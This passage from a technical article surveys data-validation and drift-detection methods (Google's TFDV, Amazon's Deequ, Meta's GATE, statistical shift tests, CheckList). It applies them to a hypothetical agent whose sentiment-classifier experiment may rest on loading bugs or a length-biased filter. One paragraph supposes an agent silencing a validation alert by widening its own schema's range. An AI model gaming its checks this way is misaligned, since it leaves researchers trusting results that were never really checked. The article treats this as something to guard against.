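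This is still one success that Google chose to report, so it does not show what a typical team gains. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning* also credits a 2% rise in Google Play installs to refreshing an old data table. The two accounts may describe the same repair, so they should not count as independent successes.

### The library in 2026

Google still maintains TensorFlow Data Validation but has stopped adding features. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) lists it among the projects that will receive only security and bug fixes, updates to stay compatible with other software, and critical fixes from the community. The *TFX* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 1.21.0 of TensorFlow Data Validation as compatible with TensorFlow 2.21 and Python 3.10 to 3.12.

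Google also offers part of the system in BigQuery, its service for storing and analyzing large tables. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* shows how to compare training and serving tables with a single command and a separate limit for each column. However, Google Cloud states that the command does not check data against a schema. A researcher with only one table and written expectations for it would need the library or a short program that does the same job.

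### A loading error in the review example

Suppose some of the files in the review example shorten the labels to "neg", "neu" and "pos". The agent's loading code expects the full words and turns any label it cannot read into "neutral". The abbreviations affect 1,500 of the 20,000 reviews, with the same mix of negative, neutral and positive labels as the rest of the data. Loading therefore increases the number of reviews labeled neutral from the correct 4,000 (20% of the dataset) to 5,200 (26%).

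Of the 1,500 reviews with abbreviated labels, 300 were neutral, so the other 1,200 now have the wrong label. About 120 of these are in the test set, three times the net difference of 40 reviews on which the agent's claim depends. The filter might appear to work because it happens to remove some of the mislabeled reviews from the training set, which would partly correct the agent's own bug.

| Check | Result |
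|---|---|
| A schema inferred after loading | Passes, because every review has one of the three allowed labels |
| Label shares in the training, validation and test sets | Pass, because all three sets have about 26% neutral reviews |
| A schema written beforehand, with 17% to 23% neutral reviews | Fails at 26% |
| A key-join between the original files and the loaded data | Fails for 1,200 reviews |

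Validation against the inferred schema would pass even though the raw files clearly show a problem, because the loading code replaced every unfamiliar value with a familiar one. If the agent had inferred the schema before converting the labels, the list of values would have had six entries, and a person reading it might have noticed the abbreviations.

Comparing the three sets with one another also fails, because they all went through the same code. The limit of one percentage point suits sets of millions of examples but is too strict for sets this small. With 16,000 training reviews and 2,000 test reviews divided at random, the neutral shares would differ by more than one point about 29% of the time, causing false alarms.

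The schema written beforehand works because its expected share does not come from the loaded data. The researcher might take it from the dataset's documentation or read the original labels of 500 randomly chosen reviews. If the true share is 20%, about 95% of such samples will contain between 16.5% and 23.5% neutral reviews, a range narrow enough to cast doubt on a figure of 26%. An ordinary list of allowed values cannot specify an expected share, but TensorFlow's *Custom Data Validation* describes how to add a rule in SQL, a language for querying data. The library applies the rule to the summary statistics and raises an alert if they do not satisfy it.

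Even this schema would miss other label errors. If the loading code swapped 500 neutral labels with 500 positive ones, the share of each label would stay the same. The key-join would find the swap if the comparison program reads the original labels correctly and does not reuse the agent's loading code. Copies of test reviews in the training set would pass all four checks, because they can have valid labels in the usual proportions.

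An agent that writes both the loading code and the schema can also make an alert disappear by widening the allowed range to 27%. The researcher can guard against this by saving the schema before the agent loads any data and recording every later change with the experiment. A change may be justified, for instance if the documentation was out of date, but the agent should have to support it with evidence from the original files.

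## Constraint checks at Amazon and alert filtering at Meta

Amazon's engineers check data with Deequ, a free library that works much like unit tests for code. An engineer writes statements, called constraints, that must be true of a dataset, and Deequ reports which ones fail. These constraints usually come from what the engineer already knows, whereas Google's system starts with a schema inferred from data.

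### How Deequ checks a dataset

*Deequ*, by Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts clicks on movie trailers. An engineer requires every trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds. If someone changes the column to milliseconds, a two-minute trailer is recorded as 120,000 and the check fails. It also fails if other code fills in missing durations with zero.

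Other constraints forbid missing or duplicate values, or require the values in one column to be smaller than those in another. For example, the start time of a viewing must be earlier than its end time. The engineer decides whether a failure produces a warning or an error.

Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, explain that Deequ translates each constraint into a statistic and a condition on it. For missing values, the statistic is

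completeness = records with a value / all records,

and the condition might be that completeness equals 1. The report includes the measured value, so an engineer can see whether a failed constraint affects a few records or most of them.

Most of these statistics are counts and sums, so Deequ can compute them together in one aggregate query that reads the data once. Finding duplicates takes longer because the database first has to group identical values.

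When a dataset grows, Deequ can store the earlier counts and add the new ones. Suppose 980,000 of a million records have a title, and a new batch adds 100,000 records, of which only 60,000 have one. Completeness falls from 98% to 94.5% for the whole dataset, but is only 60% in the new batch. Deequ computes both figures, and here the batch figure makes the problem much easier to see.

### Suggested constraints

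Like Google's library, Deequ can profile a dataset and suggest constraints, such as which columns must be complete and which values are allowed. For a partly empty column, it estimates a plausible range for the true share of filled-in values and proposes the lower end as the minimum.

Schelter and colleagues tested Deequ's suggested constraints by profiling 10% of a dataset and checking them on the other 90%. All the constraints for 50,000 Reddit comments held, but two for 5,180 Twitter users failed. One was a list of languages that left out rare ones such as Turkish, and the other wrongly required every user to have a different number of posts. A model that predicts from a column's name whether its values should be unique gave the constraint on posts a 2% chance of being right, so Deequ could drop it. The failed language list led the researchers to notice that the data contained both "en-gb"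 and "en-GB".

This test measures how often the suggestions raise an alert on data from the same source, not how many errors they would catch.

### Three constraints for the review example

A researcher could write these constraints for the review example:

| Data | Constraint | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 reviews after loading | `isComplete("text", "label")` | Code that loses the text or label of some reviews |
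| Training and test reviews of the filtered run, combined | `isUnique("text")` | Exact copies of test reviews in the training set |
| Training reviews of the filtered run | `hasSize(n => n >= 8000 && n < 16000)` | A filter that removes nothing, or more than half of the reviews |

The uniqueness constraint could overturn the agent's claim. Suppose the filtering code rebuilds the training set and accidentally includes 250 test reviews. The baseline gets 16% of the test reviews wrong, or about 40 of these 250. If the new classifier has memorized all 250, it gains about 40 correct answers, which accounts for the entire reported improvement.

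The check only works on the combined data, because each copied review appears just once in each set. It would miss a copy with an extra space. It could also flag matching reviews from two customers who both wrote "Great product", so the researcher may want to exempt very short reviews.

The completeness constraint would miss the loading error that turned unfamiliar labels into "neutral", because no label is missing afterwards. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, by Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, describes this as a common problem, because engineers often replace missing values with valid ones to keep a pipeline running, and the replacements then pass the checks.

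Writing the size constraint requires some idea of how many reviews the filter should remove. A filter that removes 3,000 reviews at random would still satisfy it.

### Why Meta's engineers silenced their alerts

Meta already had schema checks like Google's and constraints like Amazon's, but Shankar and colleagues report that these did not identify its model failures precisely enough. Its pipelines had tens of thousands of features, and the engineers responsible for a model had often not created them. Listing and updating the right constraints for each feature was too much work.

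Meta therefore encouraged a simpler rule, which alerted the engineer on call when a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%. Too many of the alerts were false, and engineers silenced them, a response known as alert fatigue. Some spent months adjusting the threshold, but the best value varied from one dataset to another, and they eventually abandoned the method.

Even a reliable check can produce many false alarms when there are many features. If each of 20,000 features has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, engineers will receive about 20 a day.

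Many alerts at Meta also concerned real changes that did no harm. If a model barely uses a broken feature, its predictions stay the same. Biessmann and colleagues point out that a check that ignores the model can therefore raise false alarms, and can also miss changes that damage the predictions. User behavior also changes on weekends and big shopping days. One bug can trigger many alerts at once, since a video app may have separate features for whether someone watched for one, two or five seconds.

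Two measures describe how well an alert system works. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alert. Suppose six days in a month have corrupted data, and a system raises an alert on ten days, including five of those six. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 83%. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

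### How GATE works

Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE to reduce the false alarms. It first summarizes each day's data with six statistics per feature: completeness, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and a measure of how far the distribution has moved since the previous day. GATE then expresses each statistic relative to the past week:

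z = (today's value − mean of the past 7 days) / standard deviation of the past 7 days.

Suppose one feature's completeness averages 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and drops to 96%. The old rule would ignore this small drop, but z is −4, which is very unusual. Another feature averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and drops to 40%. The old rule would raise an alert because completeness fell by a third, but z is only −2.

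Next, GATE groups features that tend to change together, using about a month of daily summaries. This takes much less computation than grouping the raw data, which can reach several petabytes a day. GATE then averages the absolute values of the z-scores within each group, so a bug that affects 500 audio features at once no longer looks like 500 separate problems.

Averaging can also hide a break in a single feature. If only one of those 500 features breaks, with a z-score of 15, it adds just 0.03 to the cluster's average. Shankar and colleagues note that a bug typically breaks a single feature. Missing the break may do little harm if the model can get similar information from the other 499, but GATE could also miss a break in a feature that matters on its own.

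Finally, GATE compares the day's cluster averages with those of many earlier days, leaving out days known to be bad. It measures the average distance to the most similar of those days and raises an alert if that distance is unusually large. A Saturday that resembles earlier Saturdays therefore triggers no alert, even if it is very different from Friday.

Engineers can then look up the features in the most unusual cluster. One Instagram model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days without anyone finding the cause. Most of its features had at least one unusual statistic. The feature names in its most unusual cluster were largely about audio, which pointed to a bug with sound.

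### The test on Instagram data

The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines that recommend media, using about a month of data from each. They counted a day as corrupted if the model's error on live predictions rose too far, its predicted probabilities no longer matched what users did, or clicks fell sharply. They repeated the test at three levels of strictness, and an engineer confirmed that the days marked as corrupted had problems worth fixing.

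Meta's engineers wanted a system that catches at least 90% of problems, so the main measure was precision at 90% recall. The baseline was an earlier research method that also compares each day with past days but treats all features equally. GATE, the best method, averaged 2.9 times the baseline's precision on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second. Shankar and colleagues report the average of the two, a 2.1-fold gain.

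The second pipeline left less room for improvement because 44% to 59% of its days were corrupted, so a system that raised an alert every day would already have had a precision in that range. The result for the first pipeline rests on few failures. When only the most severe problems counted, about five of its 30 days were corrupted. A method had to catch all five to reach 90% recall, so a single difficult day could greatly affect its precision. At that severity level, a simpler statistical test did as well as GATE.

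Shankar and colleagues say that GATE reduced alert fatigue, but they do not report how many fewer alerts engineers received than under the rule they had silenced.

### What an agent's earlier runs can add

Declaring constraints requires knowledge of the data. GATE instead relies on a history, and its alerts seemed almost random during its first week because it had too few days to compare. Shankar and colleagues suggest that simpler rules, such as the 30% drop, may work better during that time. An experiment that runs only once never builds up a history, so it has to rely on declared constraints.

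An agent that runs hundreds of similar experiments builds a history of results. Suppose it has run 200 experiments, each with a new random sample of 20,000 reviews from the same source, and about 20% of the reviews were neutral each time. That share would normally vary by about 0.3 percentage points between samples. If a change to the loading code raises it to 26% in the next run, the difference is obvious even if nobody has written a rule about neutral reviews.

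Deequ can similarly compare a metric with its past values. Schelter and colleagues tracked the daily share of controversial comments on several Reddit boards and flagged days more than three standard deviations above the earlier average. The flagged days also tended to have many deleted users, a sign of trolling.

However, if all 200 experiments used the same faulty loading code, 26% would look normal. GATE partly avoids this problem by leaving out days when the model performed badly, but an agent may have no record of which past runs were wrong. Experiments also differ on purpose. For example, a new filter that removes half of the training data should change the statistics, so an alert about that change would be a false alarm.

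### Language models that write constraints

Language models could reduce the work of writing constraints. In *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026), they read both the data and the code that uses it. *Towards Automated Task-Aware Data Validation* (Chen and Schelter, 2025) presented an early prototype of this idea.

In one example, a travel company's code emails customers after a completed booking. The code crashes if a completed booking has no email address, but Deequ's suggested constraints missed this because they came only from a sample of the data. They also raised a false alarm about a rare customer category that the code could handle. PrismaDV finds which columns the code uses, works out what the code assumes about them, and turns those assumptions into constraints. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) presents an interactive version that links each constraint to the relevant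 lines of code.

Chen and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

PrismaDV beat the other methods by more than 20 points on 63 tests of how well they found individual constraints, and by more than 26 points on 60 tasks that tested whether the constraints could predict the effects of data errors.

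*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) starts from a record known to be faulty. At the Austrian Post, for example, confusing Lienz and Linz can cause a failed delivery. A language model writes rules to catch the error, and a program discards those that don't run or don't flag the original record. The average F1 score at this stage was 0.66, but only 0.4 for contradictions between columns. Telling the model which column was wrong, and in what way, raised the average by 0.33 compared with showing it only the record.

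After a final selection that allowed no false alarms, the rules caught at least half of the faulty records in four of the five datasets. For the tax dataset, allowing six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to almost 100%. The selection and the measurement appear to use the same test data, so the rules may do worse on new data.

Newer models do well when they can run the constraints they write and revise them. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for linear rules relating several columns, running and revising constraints raised Claude Sonnet 5's recall from 0.633 to 0.919. For multi-column rules based on equations, GPT-5.6 Luna reached perfect precision and recall.

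Adding more rules does not always improve coverage. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model wrote 25 tests, of which nine caught something new, four were duplicates and 12 added nothing. Even the nine may be less useful than they appear, because the researchers used the same errors to generate and evaluate the tests.

Deriving constraints from code has a further problem in agent-run research. PrismaDV assumes that the code works correctly on a sample of the data, but a reader of the agent's results needs to find out whether it does. A model that reads the faulty loading code in the review example could reasonably conclude that unfamiliar labels are allowed.

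A researcher could instead give the model the experiment's plan but not the agent's code. If the plan is for the filter to change only the training set, the test set must be identical in both runs, which a short program can check by comparing the two files.

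## Statistical tests for a change in the data

A two-sample test needs only two sets of data, while the checks at Google, Amazon and Meta need a schema, a list of constraints or a history of earlier batches. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Researchers often call a p-value below 0.05 significant. At that threshold, about one comparison in 20 raises a false alarm when nothing has changed.

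Most classical two-sample tests handle only one number per item, according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023). One number is enough for the length of a review, but an image consists of hundreds or thousands. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of testing such data.

### Reducing the data, then testing it

Most of the methods they compared first turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, then run a two-sample test on those lists.

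Standard compression methods can do the first stage, and so can a classifier that already sorts the images into ten classes. For each image, the classifier computes ten probabilities, such as 0.90 for a six and 0.07 for a zero. These are its soft outputs, and its hard prediction is the most likely class. If the images become blurred, the probability of a six may fall to 0.60 while six remains the most likely class, which changes the soft outputs but not the hard prediction. Any reduction can still hide a change, because two different images can have the same ten probabilities.

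For the second stage, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of values of a single number. Let F_p(z) be the share of the first set at or below the value z, and F_q(z) the same share for the second set. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

If 90% of the reviews in one set have at most 150 words and only 80% in the other, Z is at least 0.10.

Ten probabilities require ten tests, and the false alarms add up. With ten independent tests at the 5% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit α by the number of tests K and raises an alarm only if

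min(p₁, …, p_K) < α / K.

For ten tests, at least one p-value must be below 0.005 to raise an alarm. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are related, but makes each test less sensitive.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids separate tests by comparing the whole lists at once. It uses a similarity measure, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is close to 1 for two similar items and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For m items x from the first dataset and n items y from the second,

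MMD² = Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn).

The first two terms are the average similarity within each dataset, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. To get a p-value, a program mixes all the items, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original split did.

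Another approach is to train a domain classifier, a model that predicts which dataset an item came from. The researcher trains it on half of each dataset and tests it on the other halves. If the datasets are the same size and come from the same distribution, it will be right about half the time. Random guessing would get 560 or more of 1,000 held-out images right less than once in 1,000 attempts, so a score that high is evidence that the distributions differ.

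### How many simulated shifts the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues used two public image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They altered only the test images, by adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. Each method received between 10 and 10,000 test images, with a 5% limit on false alarms. The researchers repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data.

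The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected:

| Reduction and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft outputs, Kolmogorov-Smirnov with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained compression network, MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Hard predictions, chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
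| Domain classifier, binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Soft outputs did best overall, and a team with a classifier already has them. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with such a strict correction did about as well as MMD. The domain classifier did badly when it had few images to learn from.

These averages depend on the mix of shifts the researchers chose. With 100 images, the soft-output method detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. When the researchers removed images of one class, the method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. A faulty data filter can cause that kind of change, so finding no change in a test on 100 items is weak evidence that the data are unchanged.

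### Real differences that do no harm

The tests also flagged a shift between the training and test images in the original MNIST data, a split that many researchers treat as random. The domain classifier can rank images by how confidently it assigns them to the test set, and many of the top-ranked images were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centered.

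A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni limit of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The researchers chose the sixes after looking at the data, which makes a small p-value easier to find, but the result would still be far below the limit after a correction for all ten digits. The difference is real but did not noticeably harm the classifier.

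*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that causes an excessive loss of performance. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the items that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, and measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. In another example, the training photographs showed objects from one side and the test photographs showed the other side. The tests detected this change, but accuracy did not fall.

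Rabanser returned to this problem in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which examined 14 shifts using models for tabular data and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. In Adult Income, a dataset of census records, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, but MMD and a test on soft outputs raised an alarm on every batch. For a shift in Amazon reviews that lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, MMD raised an alarm on 34% of batches and the soft-output test on 25%.

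A test that looks only at inputs cannot reliably separate the two cases. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the right answer for each input stays the same, the change in the error rate is

error under Q − error under P = Q(M) − P(M),

where P is the old distribution and Q the new one. Suppose a classifier fails only on sarcastic reviews, which make up 10% of the data. A flood of toy reviews in December changes the vocabulary, but the error rate stays at 10% unless the share of sarcastic reviews changes. Without labels, nobody knows exactly which reviews belong to M.

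Nguyen and colleagues also built a detector meant to react mainly to harmful shifts. It raised no alarms on Adult Income, but it raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches from a bank marketing dataset, where the loss of 4.4 points was below the limit for harm.

### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their current borrowers resemble the ones behind a credit model. They divide a feature such as income into bins and compare the share of people in each bin. If pᵢ is the current share and qᵢ the earlier one,

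PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and usual limits of the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book on credit scoring. Under those limits, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. But *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, treats a value above 0.2 as significant.

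These limits can miss serious faults. In the review example, the loading error that mislabeled 1,200 reviews gives a PSI of only 0.02 for the label shares.

The limits are also the same for every sample size. Potgieter and colleagues explain that when nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of current items and B the number of bins. The average PSI from chance alone is therefore about (B − 1) / n. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 items and 0.045 for 200. In their simulations without any change, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 and in 0.9% of samples of 100.

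P-values have the opposite weakness. In a large dataset, even a trivial change can be statistically significant, as Google's chi-squared experiment showed. Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that accounts for both the size of a change and random variation. The bank first chooses the largest acceptable change in any bin, and the test raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that a bin has changed by more than that limit.

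### False alarms over 30 simulated days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted how often several methods raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Each simulated day was a random batch from Adult Income, which has 14 features, and each run lasted 30 days. The limit for PSI was 0.2. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm over five runs:

| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, uncorrected | Kolmogorov-Smirnov with Bonferroni |
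|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Chance alone would produce the PSI result for 50 records. By the chi-squared approximation, each feature has about a 35% chance of a PSI above 0.2, so with 14 independent features almost every day has an alarm. At 100 records, the same calculation gives about 7 days with an alarm, far fewer than the 29 that Singh counted. Features with many rare values may account for the rest, since small batches represent them badly.

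The results for the Bonferroni correction are less trustworthy. Singh's abstract states that the correction reduces false alarms, but the counts are identical with and without it for both the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MMD. Singh also miscalculates the corrected limit, giving 0.05/14 as about 0.007 instead of 0.0036.

Even the uncorrected counts look too low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% limit would raise at least one false alarm on about 15 of 30 days. Related features and features with few distinct values would lower that number, but the highest count for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is 0.4. MMD runs one test a day on all the features together, so it should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days, but its average across all batch sizes was 0.18. A limit of 0.007 would give about 0.2 days, so the "uncorrected" runs may have used the stricter limit by mistake. Whatever the cause, these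 counts don't measure the effect of the correction.

Singh also tested detection by gradually raising the ages in the data by up to 20 years. With 200 records a day, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, PSI on 84% and MMD on none. Singh attributes MMD's failure to its default settings. The experiment also changed only one feature, which suits methods that test each feature separately.

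### Detectors for continuous streams

When a product receives examples one at a time and the right answers later, engineers can use stream detectors. Many of these monitor the model's error rate and send an alert when it increases. Others monitor only the inputs.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. The researchers shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point. One change removed all later examples in which a chosen feature was above its median, much as a filter might remove long reviews. When this change was sudden, a detector that watches only the inputs had an average rank of 12.7 out of 14. It ranked first on every dataset when the researchers reordered the features. Two error-rate detectors, SEED and STEPD, were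 the most consistent across the changes, but they need a label for every example.

An error-rate detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared three detectors on one stream, using a score that rewards fast detection, few misses and few false alarms. DDM, an error-rate detector, came first with a score of 29.6 when the model was a naive Bayes classifier, and last with 1.1 when it was a decision tree. In the paper's main comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, no detector was best on every measure.

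An alarm is more useful if engineers can tell from it whether to retrain. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the rule that links inputs to labels. The detector that used only the inputs missed every change in the rule. One error-rate detector raised a false alarm in every run where nothing changed, and DDM did so in 65% of those runs according to the paper's results table, or 80% according to its text. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by just 0.2 points.

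Oda's own detector made no mistakes in 40 simulated runs, but that result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%. It needs labels to detect a change in the rule relating inputs to labels, so it reacts later when labels arrive late.

### Long reviews in the review example

Suppose the agent says its filter removes unhelpful reviews, but the filter removes every review of more than 150 words. If these make up 10% of the 16,000 training reviews, 14,400 remain. Someone checking the agent's work could use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the word counts of the remaining reviews with those of the 2,000 test reviews.

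All of the filtered training reviews have at most 150 words, compared with 90% of the test reviews, so Z = 0.10. With samples of this size, a value above about 0.032 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value for 0.10 is around 10⁻¹⁵, so the result would still be significant if the reviewer had tested hundreds of other properties and applied the Bonferroni correction.

The two sets therefore differ in length by far more than chance would explain. To confirm that the filter is the cause, the reviewer can repeat the test with the unfiltered training set, where the difference should disappear. If the agent saved both versions, reading some of the 1,600 reviews that the filter removed is even simpler, and would show that the agent's description of the filter is wrong or at least incomplete.

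A result that is not significant would not show that the filter does not select reviews by length. If the filter removed only reviews of more than 400 words, and these made up 2% of the data, Z would be about 0.02, and the test would usually miss the change.

The soft-output method would not help in the review example. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on validation and test data, and both of those sets keep their long reviews. Comparing soft outputs on the training and test reviews would also pick up a difference in confidence, because a classifier is usually more confident about examples it was trained on.

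MMD could compare the texts themselves once a program has turned each review into a list of numbers. But *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) found that, with one such encoding, MMD detected drift even when none had been introduced. The reviewer should therefore first run the test on random halves of the unfiltered training set, where it should rarely detect drift.

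None of these tests can show whether the two-point gain is real or whether the filter harmed the classifier. Earlier research on text length does not settle the second question either. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025) found that a language model's overall accuracy in judging the tone of reviews was fairly stable across lengths. But in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), scores on other language tasks fell when a length limit separated the test sentences from the training sentences.

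The reviewer does not have to guess, because the test reviews already have labels. The results might look like this:

| Test reviews | Right without filtering | Right with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 reviews of up to 150 words | 1,520 | 1,580 |
| 200 reviews of more than 150 words | 160 | 140 |
| All 2,000 reviews | 1,680 | 1,720 |

Accuracy on long reviews falls from 80% to 70%, although overall accuracy rises. With only 200 long reviews and one run of each method, part of that fall could be chance. The reviewer would need more runs, and preferably more long reviews, to measure the harm.

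## CheckList and behavioral tests of language models

The test set in the review example contains whatever customers wrote. If few reviews use a certain construction, overall accuracy is weak evidence of how the classifier handles it. A behavioral test gives the model inputs chosen to test a particular behavior and checks its outputs, without examining the model's internals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method called CheckList.

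### How the grid works

A CheckList user fills in a grid. Each row is a capability that many language tasks require, such as knowing common words, coping with typos, recognizing names or understanding negation. Each column is one of three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple examples with known answers that check one behavior. For instance, "This was a good flight" should count as positive. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

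Invariance and directional tests only compare the model's answers before and after a change to the input, so they work on unlabeled text. For the same reason, a model that is wrong both times can pass.

To produce many examples, the user writes a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and a list of words for each gap. A program generates every combination, including "I didn't love the food". A language model can suggest more words, which the user sorts into positive, negative and neutral. The failure rate is the share of examples that the tested model fails.

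### Three tests for the review example

Someone checking the agent's two classifiers could start with the template "I {NEGATION} recommend this {PRODUCT} to {PERSON}." Four negations ("would not", "wouldn't", "can't", "could never"), ten products and five kinds of people give 200 sentences, all of them negative. The other two tests add a sentence to 300 real reviews. The results might look like this:

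| Type | Test | Expected result | Failures without filtering | Failures with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The 200 sentences above | Negative | 30 (15%) | 90 (45%) |
| Invariance | Begin with "I ordered this in {MONTH}." and change the month | Same class for both months | 12 (4%) | 9 (3%) |
| Directional | End with "It broke after {TIME}." | No more positive than before | 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) |

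The filtered classifier has become much worse at negation, even though its overall accuracy rose by two points. This is possible because few reviews depend on a negation. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 test reviews do, and each classifier fails on them at the same rate as on the template. The filtered classifier then gets 33 of the 60 right, down from 51, but it gets 1,687 of the other 1,940 right, up from 1,629, so the total rises from 1,680 to 1,720. Even getting all 60 wrong would lower the original classifier's accuracy by only about 2.6 points.

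Google's rubric includes checking accuracy on important slices of the data, which could also reveal this failure if someone thought to pick out those 60 reviews. A template can produce as many examples as the tester wants, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The 200 sentences use only four different negations, so a classifier that misreads just two of them, "can't" and "could never", could fail on up to 100 sentences. The 45% also depends on the mix of phrases the tester chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the classifier will fail on real customers' reviews.

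### The results from 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in late 2019. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models trained further on movie reviews, which had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on that task. In the paper's summary grid, Google's service failed 76.4% of the negation examples. The full results include these failure rates:

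| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

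BERT and RoBERTa had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the movie reviews with a negation, so even accuracy on that slice had not exposed the problem. Real sentences often contain other clues, and a model can ignore the "not" in "The plot is not funny and the acting is awful" and still give the right answer.

The last row is weaker evidence against the research models than it appears, because their training data had only positive and negative labels. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Both models also failed more than 80% of the tests on plainly neutral sentences without a negation.

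Other tasks produced similar failures. Both models were about 91% accurate at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, which is above human accuracy on that benchmark. But RoBERTa failed 98.6% of the examples in which one question was the passive form of the other, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?"

### Two user studies

The first study was with the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service. The team already used public benchmarks and its own tests for negation and emojis, and it had fixed many bugs that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, without seeing the researchers' tests, the team came up with roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Half of the roughly 30 were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about equally between the other two types.

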